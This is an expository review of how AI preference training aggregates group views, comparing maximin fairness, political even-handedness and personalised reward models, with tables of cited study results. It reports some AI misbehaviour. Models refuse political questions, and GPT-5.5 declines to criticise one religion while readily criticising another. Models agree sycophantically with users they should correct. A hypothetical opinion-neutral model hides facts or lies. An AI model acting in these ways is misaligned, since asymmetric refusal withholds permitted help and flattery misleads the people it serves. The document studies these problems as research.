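A group that is hard to please has even more influence. If a tiny fourth group values A and B at 0 and C at 0.1, it is the worst-off group under every policy, so maximin always gives C. Compared with the earlier mixture, the new group gains less than 0.05 and Group 1 loses about 0.18. A group that only pretended to be this hard to please would get the same result.

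A guaranteed minimum limits this influence, because a group has no further claim once it reaches the minimum. A minimum of 0.4 fails for the fourth group, which can never reach it.

Another reply is to protect only groups above a certain size. Germany has a similar rule for federal elections, where a party normally needs 5% of the vote to win seats from its party list. A threshold prevents a handful of people from controlling the output, and it excludes groups with too little data for a reliable reward model. But it also excludes the smallest minorities, who may need protection most. German law therefore exempts parties that represent national minorities from the threshold.

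A developer can also give the worst-off group extra weight while still counting average satisfaction. Ramesh and colleagues accept that a pure worst-case objective may be too conservative, and suggest a parameter that balances it against the average. In the original example, if the worst-off group's satisfaction gets less than about 15% of the weight and average satisfaction gets the rest, the model still always gives B. Between 15% and 38%, the best policy is 46% B and 54% C, which is worth at least 0.54 to every group and 0.60 on average. Above 38%, the best policy is the full maximin mixture. If Group 3 shrinks to 0.1% of the population, the weight has to exceed 27% before the model gives C at all, so this method takes some account of group size.

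*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) tested a gradual version on three small models, using survey data from different countries and from demographic groups in the United States. Every group always kept some weight, and groups that the model had matched poorly got more. This improved the worst group's score by up to 28% compared with simple averaging. The worst group also usually scored higher than when the model was trained on the worst group alone, apparently because training on one group at a time discards what the model could learn from the others. In one of the exceptions, when Llama-3.2-3B ranked answers to the US questions, training on the worst group alone gave that group a slightly higher score (0.294 against 0.285), but the average across groups was lower (0.434 against 0.499).

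Damping can also remove the preferences it is supposed to protect. In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026), Oh, Deepak and colleagues trained reward models for seven countries and gave less weight to choices that a general reward model strongly disagreed with, reasoning that these were more likely to be errors or extreme views. Using the weights alone lowered average accuracy on each country's most distinctive preferences from 27.4% to 18.2%. When the researchers also dropped the choices that the general model already predicted and then tuned the method, accuracy on the distinctive preferences was 28.7%, and overall accuracy rose from 62.1% to 63.4%. They don't regard higher accuracy on the distinctive preferences as always better, since it may mean that a model has become skewed. But the weights depend only on the size of the disagreement, so they reduce the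 influence of unusual convictions as well as mistakes.

### Finding the groups

Maximin and guaranteed minimums both require a list of groups, which clustering the raters can supply. Chakraborty and colleagues' clustering sorted every rater correctly by the fourth round, but GPT-4 simulated those raters, and they came from two sharply opposed groups. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) simulated 60 raters who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. The clusters the study found scored 0.44, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means a perfect match with the true groups.

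Even with these rough clusters, training a separate reward model for each one raised overall accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9% and narrowed the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 points. The group that the single reward model had served best became the worst served, although its accuracy also rose. But clusters don't help if they have no connection to people's preferences. When Wang and colleagues assigned people to groups at random, their method lost its advantage.

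The list of groups can also hide the people who most need protection. If the developer in the running example knew only about Group 1 and "everyone else", always giving B would look excellent, because it is worth 0.70 to Group 1 and an average of 0.69 to the rest, even though Group 3 gets nothing. People also belong to several groups at once. Equal satisfaction is only one kind of equality, and *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026), for instance, requires the reward model to predict each group's choices equally well.

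### Worst off compared with what

Suppose two groups each value only their own answer, which is worth 0.5 to the first group and 1.0 to the second. The model gives the first group's answer with probability p and the second group's answer otherwise. The first group's expected satisfaction is then 0.5p, and the second group's is 1 − p. The worse-off group does best when these are equal, at p = 2/3.

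A developer could instead measure how much each group loses compared with always getting its own answer, and minimize the larger loss. The first group loses 0.5 × (1 − p) and the second loses p, so the larger loss is smallest when the two are equal, at p = 1/3. The first group's answer falls from two thirds of the output to one third, though neither group's preferences have changed. If the developer measures satisfaction as a percentage of the most each group could get, the result is p = 1/2.

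There is an argument for each baseline. Equalising satisfaction helps the group that gets less satisfaction from any answer. Equalising loss means that neither group gives up more than the other by sharing a model. Using percentages makes sense if one group's 0.5 and another's 1.0 aren't comparable.

*A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025), which is about training software agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners, gives a practical reason to measure loss instead of score. Every strategy fails with some partners, so an agent that trains to raise its lowest score can focus on those partners and learn nothing. Its loss with them is zero, because it could not have done better. Measuring loss also stops the tiny fourth group above from changing the policy. That group can never lose more than 0.1, so the policy returns to 15% A, 30% B and 55% C.

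A third possible baseline is what each group got before training. If the starting model gives A, B and C equally often, the three groups in the running example start at 0.70, 0.50 and 0.40. No policy improves on that for all three groups, so a developer who wanted to maximise the smallest improvement would leave the model unchanged.

Preference data can't show which group is worst off, because the Bradley-Terry model fixes only the differences between scores. Suppose each group's reward model has learned scores equal to the values in the example. Adding 0.3 to all of Group 3's scores wouldn't change any predicted choice, but Group 3 would look better off, and maximin would cut C from 55% of the output to 32%. Ramesh and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing prediction errors instead of scores. However, a group whose members choose almost at random will always be hard to predict, so the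 training may keep favouring it when there is little left to learn.

A guaranteed minimum level of satisfaction has the same weakness, because a minimum of 0.4 has no meaning until someone defines the scale. Rights don't have this problem, because a developer can check whether an answer insults a group without measuring anyone's satisfaction.

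## The view that it should treat opposing viewpoints evenly, whatever their popularity

A rule against insults protects large and small groups equally. An even-handed model would also disregard group size in everything else it does with a dispute. If support for stricter gun laws fell from 55% to 45%, a model that follows the majority would switch sides and a proportional model would adjust its mix of answers, but an even-handed model would answer as before. In the three-group example, the sizes of the groups would not affect its answers.

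A model can treat viewpoints equally within one answer or across several requests, and it can do either without the other. If a user asks whether gun laws should be stricter, an even-handed answer gives both sides a fair hearing. If the user asks for a persuasive essay in favour of stricter laws, spending half of it on the other side would make it a bad essay. In that case the model is even-handed if it would write an equally good essay for someone who asked for the opposite.

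### The case from liberal neutrality

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls argues that people who live under free institutions will disagree about religion and about what makes a life good, even when all of them are reasonable. The state has power over everyone, so it should not set out to promote one of these outlooks over the others. This applies even to a majority's outlook, because a state that promoted the religion of 90% of its citizens would still be using everyone's institutions to advance the beliefs of some. The First Amendment to the US Constitution similarly stops the government from restricting speech because of the view expressed, however few people share it.

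In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) apply these principles to AI developers. They argue that neutrality respects people's freedom to make up their own minds, and that it is often hard to know which viewpoint is best. They also accept that private companies have free speech rights, and that many people prefer models that agree with them. Rawls's argument applies less directly to a company than to a state, because a company can't coerce its users as a state can, and they can switch to another chatbot. The argument is stronger when a few companies supply most of the answers, or when a government buys the model.

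In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz rejects the idea that governments must stay neutral about what makes a life good. But he also observes that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and Fisher and colleagues build on this point. They think complete neutrality is impossible because a moderate position is still a political position, silence helps whichever side is already stronger, and the ideal of neutrality itself favours values such as tolerance and civility. Nobody can fully check for neutrality either, because the effects of an answer are uncertain and its maker's intentions are hidden. So no answer is neutral in every respect, but one can still be more neutral than another, just as a judge with political opinions can apply the same rules of evidence to both parties.

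### The risk of mass persuasion

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) starts from the influence that models already have. In early 2024, Yujin Potter and colleagues had American voters talk about politics with several language models. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of voters as 935. Nobody told the models to persuade anyone, but people of all political orientations became more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden. The shift was up to two percentage points, more than Donald Trump's winning margin in the popular vote that November. The researchers did tell the models to include their "own subjective thoughts", so the result may overstate the effect of a chatbot that doesn't offer opinions.

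A popular chatbot can expose millions of people who think of it as a neutral tool to the same slight bias. Newspapers are also biased, but in different directions, and their readers usually know which. Supporters of even-handedness want to limit the chatbot's influence without first agreeing on which side deserves to win.

A shift in people's political opinions after they talk to a model is not enough to show that the model is biased. If one side has better arguments, a fair account of the dispute should persuade some people. Developers could try to train a model to have no effect on political opinions by measuring how conversations change people's voting intentions and penalising any change. Stray argues that the resulting model would try to stop people from changing their minds, even for good reasons, and might hide important facts or lie to do so. A definition of even-handedness therefore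 has to cover how the model treats each side's arguments.

### Eight approximations

Fisher and colleagues describe eight ways to approximate neutrality. Four apply to a single response, three to everything one system produces, and one to all the AI systems in use. They rate each approach by whether it is useful, safe, clear and fair, and whether it leaves users in control of the information they get.

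| Level | Approximation | What it involves | Criteria it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | Refusal | Declining to answer | Usefulness, user control |
| Response | Avoidance | Giving related information without answering | Clarity, user control |
| Response | Reasonable pluralism | Presenting all reasonable viewpoints | Safety, clarity |
| Response | Output transparency | Labelling a biased response as biased | Safety, fairness |
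| System | Uniform neutrality | Giving nearly the same answer whatever the accompanying information | User control |
| System | Reflective neutrality | Giving each user a system that shares the user's bias | Safety, fairness |
| System | System transparency | Describing the system's overall bias | Safety, fairness |
| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | Having many systems that answer differently | Safety, clarity |

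Even the safer methods can introduce bias. If someone asks what share of a budget should go to schools, and the model avoids the question by stating that the current share is 30%, some readers will take this as an endorsement of 30%. Refusing to answer can hurt members of a minority who need to know their legal rights, and refusing only one side's requests is itself a bias. Uniform neutrality has the best ratings, but its definition requires only consistency, so a model that gave everyone the same one-sided answer would meet it.

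Reasonable pluralism is close to Overton pluralism, named after the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable at a given time. In 2026, Elinor Poole-Dayan and colleagues introduced a measure of Overton pluralism called the OvertonScore, which reflects the proportion of views in the window that a response includes. According to Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, adding another view always improves this score. In practice, it also makes the response longer, and people on one side may like it less. Coverage also doesn't guarantee that a response presents each view well, since it could give one view three paragraphs and the others a sentence each.

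### Maximum equal approval

In a 2025 essay, Stray proposed a definition that people on each side can test. On a controversial question, the model should give an answer that an equal percentage of each side would call fair to their view, and that percentage should be as high as possible. Stray calls this "maximum equal approval" and compares it to Wikipedia's policy of writing from a neutral point of view. A side with 5% of the population counts as much as one with 95%, because the percentages are taken within each side.

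Stray and colleagues later stated the definition formally. Let s₁ and s₂ be the two sides' approval scores for a response, between 0 and 1. A response is on the Pareto frontier if no other response raises one side's score without lowering the other's. The maximum equal approval response is the one on the frontier with the smallest imbalance between s₁ and s₂. The frontier can have only one point where the scores are equal, because if there were two, one would have higher scores from both sides. If the frontier is continuous and crosses the line of equal scores, the crossing point also maximizes the lower of the two scores.

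The definition therefore overlaps with maximin. If the values in the running example stand for approval, and the model can mix its answers, both rules select the same mixture, worth 0.58 to every group. The rules can disagree when the model has only a few responses to choose from. Suppose one response scores 0.52 and 0.50 with the two sides, and another scores 0.51 and 0.80. The smallest-difference rule selects the first, but maximin selects the second, which lowers one side's score by 0.01 and raises the other's by 0.30.

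The case for equal treatment is partly about trust. Stray and colleagues compare the model to a mediator, who needs both sides to keep listening. They think a source everyone trusts is better than hostile groups each trusting their own, though they don't want every AI system to be neutral.

To test the idea, they recruited 7,434 people in the United States and chose 20 issues that depend on values, such as abortion and carbon taxes. They took 200 prompts from Reddit posts, some neutral and some angry, and generated eight responses to each. Five were the default answers of different models. GPT-5.4 wrote the other three: one favoring each side, and a balanced response with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs. Participants stated their position on an issue, read one response and rated it without knowing which model had produced it. The table gives average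 approval and the percentage of issues on which each response was best by the standard of maximum equal approval.

| Response | Conservative side | Liberal side | Best on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |
| GPT-5.4, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
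| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |

People who disagreed about an issue could often approve of the same answer. The balanced response scored only slightly lower with each side than a response written entirely from that side's perspective. Grok's default answers were also almost exactly balanced, but both sides liked them less, and the answers reached the frontier on only 5% of issues. Equal approval is therefore a weak standard on its own, since an answer that both sides dislike equally also meets it.

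The averages hide drops in approval on some issues. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced response than for the conservative one, and on moving money from the police to social services, liberals' approval fell by 14%. The researchers attributed such drops to people objecting to any mention of the other side. Because each participant read only one response per issue, the study doesn't show whether people would keep using a balanced model if a partisan one were available, although approval was closely related to what they said about future use.

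As under maximin, a side that is hard to please, or pretends to be, can shift the result in its favor. This did not happen in the American study, where the two sides rated the balanced response nearly equally, but it could if people knew that their ratings would train the model.

### The US procurement rule

Even-handedness is also a condition for selling language models to the US government. In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which set out two "Unbiased AI Principles":

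- Truth-seeking: models must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- Ideological neutrality: models must be nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into the outputs unless a user prompts them or can readily see them.

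The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or memo M-26-04, sets out how agencies should apply the order. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their procurement policies. Vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, documentation of the model, resources for users and a way to report violations. For some uses, agencies can also ask for the results of bias tests, such as tests with pairs of political prompts. A vendor that refuses to correct violations can lose its contract. The memo exempts national security systems and expires two years after it was issued unless the office's director decides otherwise.

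The memo sets no passing score and no method for deciding what is neutral. Its ban on intentionally encoding partisan judgements doesn't clearly cover a political lean that nobody planned, which preference training can produce. The exception for judgements that users can readily see resembles Fisher and colleagues' output transparency, which they rate as failing on fairness. Some agencies have gone further. In May 2026, the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) made bias testing and a mitigation plan mandatory in the solicitations it covers, and listed prompt-pair analysis among the independent tests.

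A more basic objection is that the government is a party to many of the disputes. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* pointed out that the order defines political bias partly by the government's own position on contested matters, including diversity, equity and inclusion. A later administration could keep the word "neutral" in the order but replace its examples of bias with opposite ones.

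### How developers measure even-handedness

Ordinary preference training combines raters' choices, so it does not tend to make a model even-handed. Developers have to pursue that aim separately, usually through written instructions or training towards written principles.

OpenAI's *sharing the latest model spec* described an earlier version of its public rules, under which models should avoid "steering users with an agenda" and be objective by default. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, reorganised the rules around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model knows and is uncertain about, and human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its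 Model Spec*, quotes a warning that a model that privately decides what "future society should choose" undermines that agency. That warning is close to the liberal case for neutrality. Mowshowitz also found the Spec's "red-line principles" unchanged. They include a pledge, which OpenAI has described separately, never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT.

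OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) reports a test with about 500 prompts, made up of five versions of a question on each of 100 topics. The versions run from charged liberal wording through neutral wording to charged conservative wording. GPT-5 graded each response on five kinds of bias:

- User invalidation: dismissing the user's viewpoint, for instance by putting the user's words in scare quotes.
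- User escalation: repeating and amplifying the user's political stance.
- Personal political expression: presenting political opinions as the model's own.
- Asymmetric coverage: emphasising one legitimate perspective when the user hasn't asked for a one-sided answer.
- Political refusals: declining a political question without a valid reason.

Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and GPT-5's scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above 0. Neutral and slightly slanted prompts produced little bias, but charged prompts produced a moderate amount. Charged liberal prompts had a larger effect than charged conservative ones.

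OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in actual use show signs of political bias. This figure covers all responses, and most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one response in a hundred were political, almost 1% of the political responses could show signs of bias and the overall figure would still be below 0.01%.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) puts more weight on comparing responses to requests from opposite sides. The company wants its model Claude to describe each side's views in terms that side would recognise and support. Its test has 1,350 pairs of prompts, covering nine kinds of task on each of 150 topics. One prompt in a pair might ask for an argument for a Democratic healthcare policy, and the other for a Republican one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses on three measures. Even-handedness means both responses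 have similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. The opposing-perspectives measure is the share of responses that acknowledge the other side, and the refusal rate is the share that decline to help.

| Model | Even-handedness | Opposing perspectives | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | – | – |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
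| GPT-5 | 89% | – | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their usual system prompts (standing instructions from the developer), while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any. Anthropic found that such prompts can noticeably change the results, so small differences in the table mean little.

Anthropic used one of its own models, Sonnet 4.5, as the grader, so it repeated part of the grading with other models. Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of the pairs and with Opus 4.1 on 94%. Human graders had agreed only 85% of the time in a similar exercise. The high agreement shows that the scoring is consistent, but the models may make the same mistakes. In an appendix, Anthropic reports that the graders differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response merely said that the issue was complex, while Claude failed the pair because that response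 did not engage with the request.

Phan and colleagues ran newer models on Anthropic's public prompts in 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91%, GPT-5.5 90%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 82% and Grok 4.3 53%. Grok 4's 96% came from a different grader and possibly different settings, so the two Grok scores don't show how much the model itself changed.

### Even help with uneven framing

A model can help both sides at equal length and still favour one through its wording. Phan and colleagues compare two sentences with the same facts. In one, a speech was well received but included controversial claims, and in the other, it included controversial claims but was well received. The second leaves a better impression. Either sentence is defensible alone, and the bias appears only when a model regularly uses the more favourable version for one side.

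To detect such patterns, the researchers matched 50 pairs of political counterparts, such as Obama and Reagan or socialism and capitalism, and asked models to argue for and against each. Sentiment consistency measures how similar the framing is within a pair, and helpfulness consistency measures how directly and substantively the model responds. When they asked GPT-5.5 to criticise Christianity, it listed harms under ten headings, including abuse, persecution and patriarchy. When asked to criticise Islam, it refused to make a "blanket attack" and criticised particular laws and movements, with reminders that most Muslims are ordinary people.

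GPT-5.5 scored 90% on Anthropic's test, but on this one it scored 76% for helpfulness and 38% for sentiment. No existing model in the study scored above 48% for sentiment. The exact scores are hard to interpret because they depend on an AI judge with three possible grades and a list of 38 manipulative techniques. They also depend on the choice of pairs. Obama and Reagan, for example, had different records, so a fair critic need not treat them identically.

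A model can easily improve one score at the expense of the other. One that hedges everything is consistent in its framing but unhelpful, while one that enthusiastically does whatever the user asks is helpful but slanted each time. Adding Anthropic's public even-handedness instructions to Claude models raised the sentiment score and lowered the helpfulness score by about the same amount. Phan and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, on about 1,000 prompts with rewards for both qualities. Sentiment consistency rose from 21% to 62%, and helpfulness from 52% to 95%. On the prompts for framing, the highest reward went to responses midway between a left-leaning and a right-leaning example, both written by another AI model. The researchers acknowledge that if those examples are lopsided, the trained model will learn a skewed midpoint.

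A model's conclusions can also favour one side. One participant in the study by Stray and colleagues complained that Claude's default answer on birthright citizenship called the opposing view "deeply difficult to defend". Anthropic's even-handedness measure compares depth, engagement and evidence, so a model could evaluate two opposing policies with equal care, favour the same party both times and still score well. OpenAI's test would penalise a model for presenting such a verdict as its own opinion, but a model can also lead readers to that verdict without stating it, by choosing its evidence carefully.

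### Who decides which sides exist

An even-handed model needs a list of sides before it can treat them equally. American tests mostly use liberals and conservatives as the sides, but Stray and colleagues found that people's views on labour unions and the death penalty had little to do with that division, so they defined the sides separately for each issue. Many issues also have more than two positions, and a readable answer can't include them all.

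For such cases, Stray and colleagues suggest dividing opinion into k clusters, so that any like-minded group with at least 1/k of the population is guaranteed representation. In the running example, three clusters guarantee a place to Groups 1 and 2 but not to Group 3, because its 15% is less than a third. Group 3 would need at least seven clusters. Popularity then affects which positions count as sides, but not how the model treats each side. The alternative is to include any reasonable view, however few people hold it, though Fisher and colleagues note that Rawls deliberately left "reasonable" vague.

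Equal treatment also depends on how finely someone divides the positions. If an overview gives A, B and C a third of the space each, and an editor then splits B into two variants and gives all four positions equal space, B's supporters get half. Giving each view space in proportion to its popularity avoids this problem, because splitting a view also splits its share.

Critics of formal equality object that treating unequal groups alike preserves the advantages of the stronger one. Stray and colleagues reply that weaker groups are often minorities, and that counting each side's approval equally gives minorities more weight than their numbers would. They add that openly favouring one side would drive the other away, and that people often disagree about which side has more power. They accept, however, that it may sometimes be right to give one side's approval more weight, and that some positions,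 such as incitement to imminent violence, should get no representation.

### When the evidence is lopsided

The traditional complaint about even-handedness is false balance, or presenting a weak position as the equal of a strong one. From 1949, the US Fairness Doctrine required broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. *AI's Political Architecture* recounts the criticisms that this kind of neutrality gives fringe views equal airtime and that the doctrine led many stations to avoid controversy altogether.

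Supporters usually reply that equal treatment applies to disputes about values. Stray and colleagues included the question of whether to tax carbon emissions but would not have asked whether the climate is changing. Anthropic's guidelines call for multiple perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and the federal rule lists truth-seeking alongside neutrality. But most political arguments mix facts and values. Whether to raise the minimum wage depends partly on how many jobs would disappear, and people's values influence which studies they trust. Axios notes that a model that focuses on factual accuracy can look politically biased when the facts favour one side.

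Stray and colleagues hope that maximum equal approval will encourage accuracy, because each side will mark down misleading arguments from the other. They present this as a hypothesis, and it could fail where both sides believe the same falsehood or where one side dislikes an accurate statement. Some participants objected to false balance. One wrote that there were not two sides to consider on school vouchers because the supporters were simply wrong, though on a question of value this remark may only show how strongly the participant disagreed. Such objections were uncommon, and only 4% of ratings of the balanced responses were very low, compared with 14% for one-sided responses.

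A better reply is that a model should apply the same standards to both sides, even when this leads to different verdicts. A teacher who marks two essays by the same criteria is even-handed, even if one gets a higher grade. This makes testing harder, because when a model offers different evidence for the two sides, the cause may be bias or a real difference in the evidence available. A test can separate the two by keeping the facts the same and changing only who is involved. *Poli-Bias* (2026) did this with legally equivalent conflicts between countries and found that one model, Qwen3.5-122B, rejected the scenario's premise for only one of the two countries in 22.3% of pairs.

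## The view that each user should get an answer fitted to them

A model that holds both sides of a dispute to the same standards still gives everybody the same answer. If two people want different answers, a personalised model gives each of them the one they want, so neither has to compromise.

### Aggregation as the source of bias

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that combining people's preferences is what biases a model, because the result suits an "average user" who doesn't exist. The paper also argues that nobody can combine conflicting preferences without making value choices. It cites Arrow's theorem on combining rankings in support, but accepts that the theorem's formal conditions don't transfer directly to preference training.

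The harm builds up when a person is in the minority on several preferences. Suppose 60% of people prefer direct answers to cautious ones, 60% prefer short answers to long ones, and 60% prefer a formal tone to a casual one. If these preferences are unrelated, a model that follows the majority each time matches all three preferences for only 22% of people and none for 6%.

In the three-group example, a personalised model gives A to Group 1, B to Group 2 and C to Group 3.

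| Policy | Average value | Value to the worst-off group |
|---|---|---|
| Always B | 0.70 | 0 |
| Random dictatorship | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Maximin mixture | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Each group's favourite | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If everyone asks equally often, personalisation produces A, B and C in the same shares as random dictatorship (51%, 34% and 15%), so all of the gain comes from matching answers to the people who want them. The developer also doesn't have to decide whether one person's 0.7 counts for more than another's 0.5, because each person's own ranking determines which answer they get.

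### How a model learns about one user

Li and colleagues give each user an embedding, a list of numbers that the language model reads along with the prompt. The embedding for user i is

eᵢ = e₀ + oᵢ

where e₀ is the same for everyone and oᵢ is a personal offset. Training adjusts the embeddings and the language model together, using a version of DPO that takes account of who made each choice. Users can also add a written description of themselves.

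Other methods personalise the reward model. A method called LoRe learns a few basic scoring functions that all users share, and gives each user a set of weights on them. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, split each weight into a population part and a personal adjustment:

user's score = sum over the basic scores of (population weight + personal adjustment) × basic score

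LoRe's weights can't be negative, so if its only basic score measured formality, it could not represent a user who dislikes formality. Eldagla and colleagues allow negative weights.

A user's profile can also be written in words. The reward model P-GenRM (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reads a user's earlier choices, writes a description of the user and a weighted list of criteria, and scores new responses against them.

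A steerable model follows a stated perspective, such as a country, a role or a value, without needing the individual's history. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a model can respond strongly to the instruction without representing the perspective faithfully. Their test measures how far the model's answers are from the group's real answers, with and without the instruction. Suppose 60% of a group supports a policy, and a model supports it 50% of the time when nobody mentions the group and 95% of the time when asked to speak for the group. The instruction moves the model in the right direction but increases its error from 10 points to 35.

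### How much personal data is enough

Eldagla and colleagues tested whether personal adjustments help predict real people's choices. They used Zhang, Milli and colleagues' five-country survey and PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. The median user in their sample from the five-country survey had supplied 225 comparisons. Their model predicted new choices about 3 points better than the reward model it started from, which scored 64%. But setting every personal adjustment to zero changed its accuracy by less than 0.1 points, so nearly all of the improvement came from the part that users share. For people the model had not seen, adjustments learned from 5 to 50 comparisons never beat the population default, and those learned from only 5 were 1.2 points worse.

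The method can find individual differences when they are large. When the researchers planted opposite preferences in two groups of PRISM users, accuracy rose from 54% to about 83%. They accept that real users may have weaker preferences, or preferences the method can't detect.

They also found an error in LoRe's published code, which stored the chosen responses as plain text and the rejected ones as lists. A model could therefore identify the rejected response by its brackets and quotation marks. After they corrected the error, accuracy fell from about 98% to 59%.

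Some results with real users are more favourable. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared a personalised reward model with a pooled one. With 12 comparisons from each new user of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers, the personalised model was 81.0% accurate, against 78.1% for the pooled model. For summaries of Reddit posts, the figures were 70.1% and 64.3%. However, the personalised model also learned from a large set of unlabelled responses, which the pooled model did not use. The best rival personalised model, which did not use them either, scored 78.4% on Chatbot Arena, about the same as the pooled model, but 69.8% on Reddit. Personalisation itself therefore seems to have helped with the summaries but hardly at all with the chatbot answers.

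P-GenRM needed only three comparisons per user to beat a pooled reward model on the Chatbot Arena data. Its accuracy was 59.8% with one comparison, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four, while the pooled model scored 67.2%. Earlier researchers had selected these users because their choices looked easy to personalise, so typical users would probably need more than three comparisons.

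Predicting choices is also easier than judging whether a personalised answer is good. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), reward models trained to judge this reached a correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings. The raters agreed with each other only moderately, and the paper concludes that, ideally, the user who receives the answer should judge it.

### Users with unusual preferences

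Personalisation should most help the people whom a pooled model serves worst. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two datasets, each with a 15% minority whose preferences were uncommon. The table gives the percentage of choices each method predicted correctly. VPL and GPO are earlier personalised methods, and P-RLHF is the embedding method of Li and colleagues.

| Method | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
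|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 56.7 | 87.9 | 31.5 | 78.8 |
| VPL | 50.3 | 86.7 | 30.9 | 77.2 |
| GPO | 34.0 | 88.8 | 33.7 | 78.2 |
| P-RLHF | 70.3 | 89.3 | 69.7 | 78.4 |
| PAFO | 75.0 | 91.1 | 74.5 | 78.7 |

VPL and GPO served the minority worse than the pooled model did on Personal-LLM. Training a personalised model still aggregates preferences, because users share most of the model's parameters and training minimises their total error. Common preferences therefore have the most influence on what the model learns.

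PAFO reduces this problem by training a separate reward model for each group, then training one model to reproduce the judgements of all of them. It needs information about the groups only during training. On Personal-LLM, the minority's own reward model predicted 86.7% of the minority's choices, about 12 percentage points more than the combined model. These users' preferences were simulated or assigned, and are probably tidier than real ones.

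### Shared outputs, defaults and labels

Some outputs have several readers. A team needs one summary of its meeting, a public website shows one answer to everyone, and a ministry can't publish a different draft of its policy for each citizen. If one person from each group in the example has to use the same text, nobody can guarantee each of them more than 0.58. A developer could produce three versions of the meeting summary, but the team would then have no common record of what it agreed.

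New users need a default. Li and colleagues use the shared embedding, e₀, while Eldagla and colleagues use the population weights. Both come from pooled data, so choosing the default again raises the question of whether to follow the majority, average everyone's preferences or protect the worst-off. Asking a question or two can quickly move users off the default if they know what they want. But people who browse without an account, or who don't want a company to keep a profile of them, stay on it permanently.

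A developer who lacks personal data may use a label such as nationality instead. In one test by Oh and colleagues, training a reward model on each country's own data made it more accurate for six of the seven countries, but lowered accuracy for South Africa from 64.1% to 61.8%. The researchers warn that countries are not monolithic, and that national averages can hide minorities within a country and encourage the idea that a culture has one fixed character. Suppose 70% of a region's people belong to Group 1 and 30% to Group 3. A model that gives everyone there A treats the 30% as typical members of their region, and they get 0.2 instead of the 1.0 they would get from personalised answers.

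Even the preferences of people who made similar choices in the past are a poor substitute for the user's own. When P-GenRM judged responses using only the preferences of eight similar users, its accuracy on PRISM fell from 65.3% to 57.7%. Wu and Bodhwani suggest that tests of steerable models include questions on which groups don't differ. If a group label changes the model's answers to those questions, the model's output shows differences that don't exist between the groups.

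### When the preferred answer misleads

The values in the example record how much people like an answer. A user who believes a false rumour might value an answer that confirms it at 1.0 and a correction at 0.1. A model that only maximises that user's satisfaction would confirm the rumour.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured how often models agree with users they should correct or challenge. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to invite such agreement, each matched to a particular invented user, and tested them on 14 models. Putting the matching user's profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average. Long analytical text with no personal content lowered it slightly, so the extra length does not explain the increase. A conversation with a different invented user also raised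 it, which suggests that some of the effect comes from personal material of any kind.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) similarly linked stored user profiles to more agreement, though information about the user did not have this effect on GPT 5.1. The paper suggests that models often personalise by mirroring the user's views, and that they could personalise in better ways.

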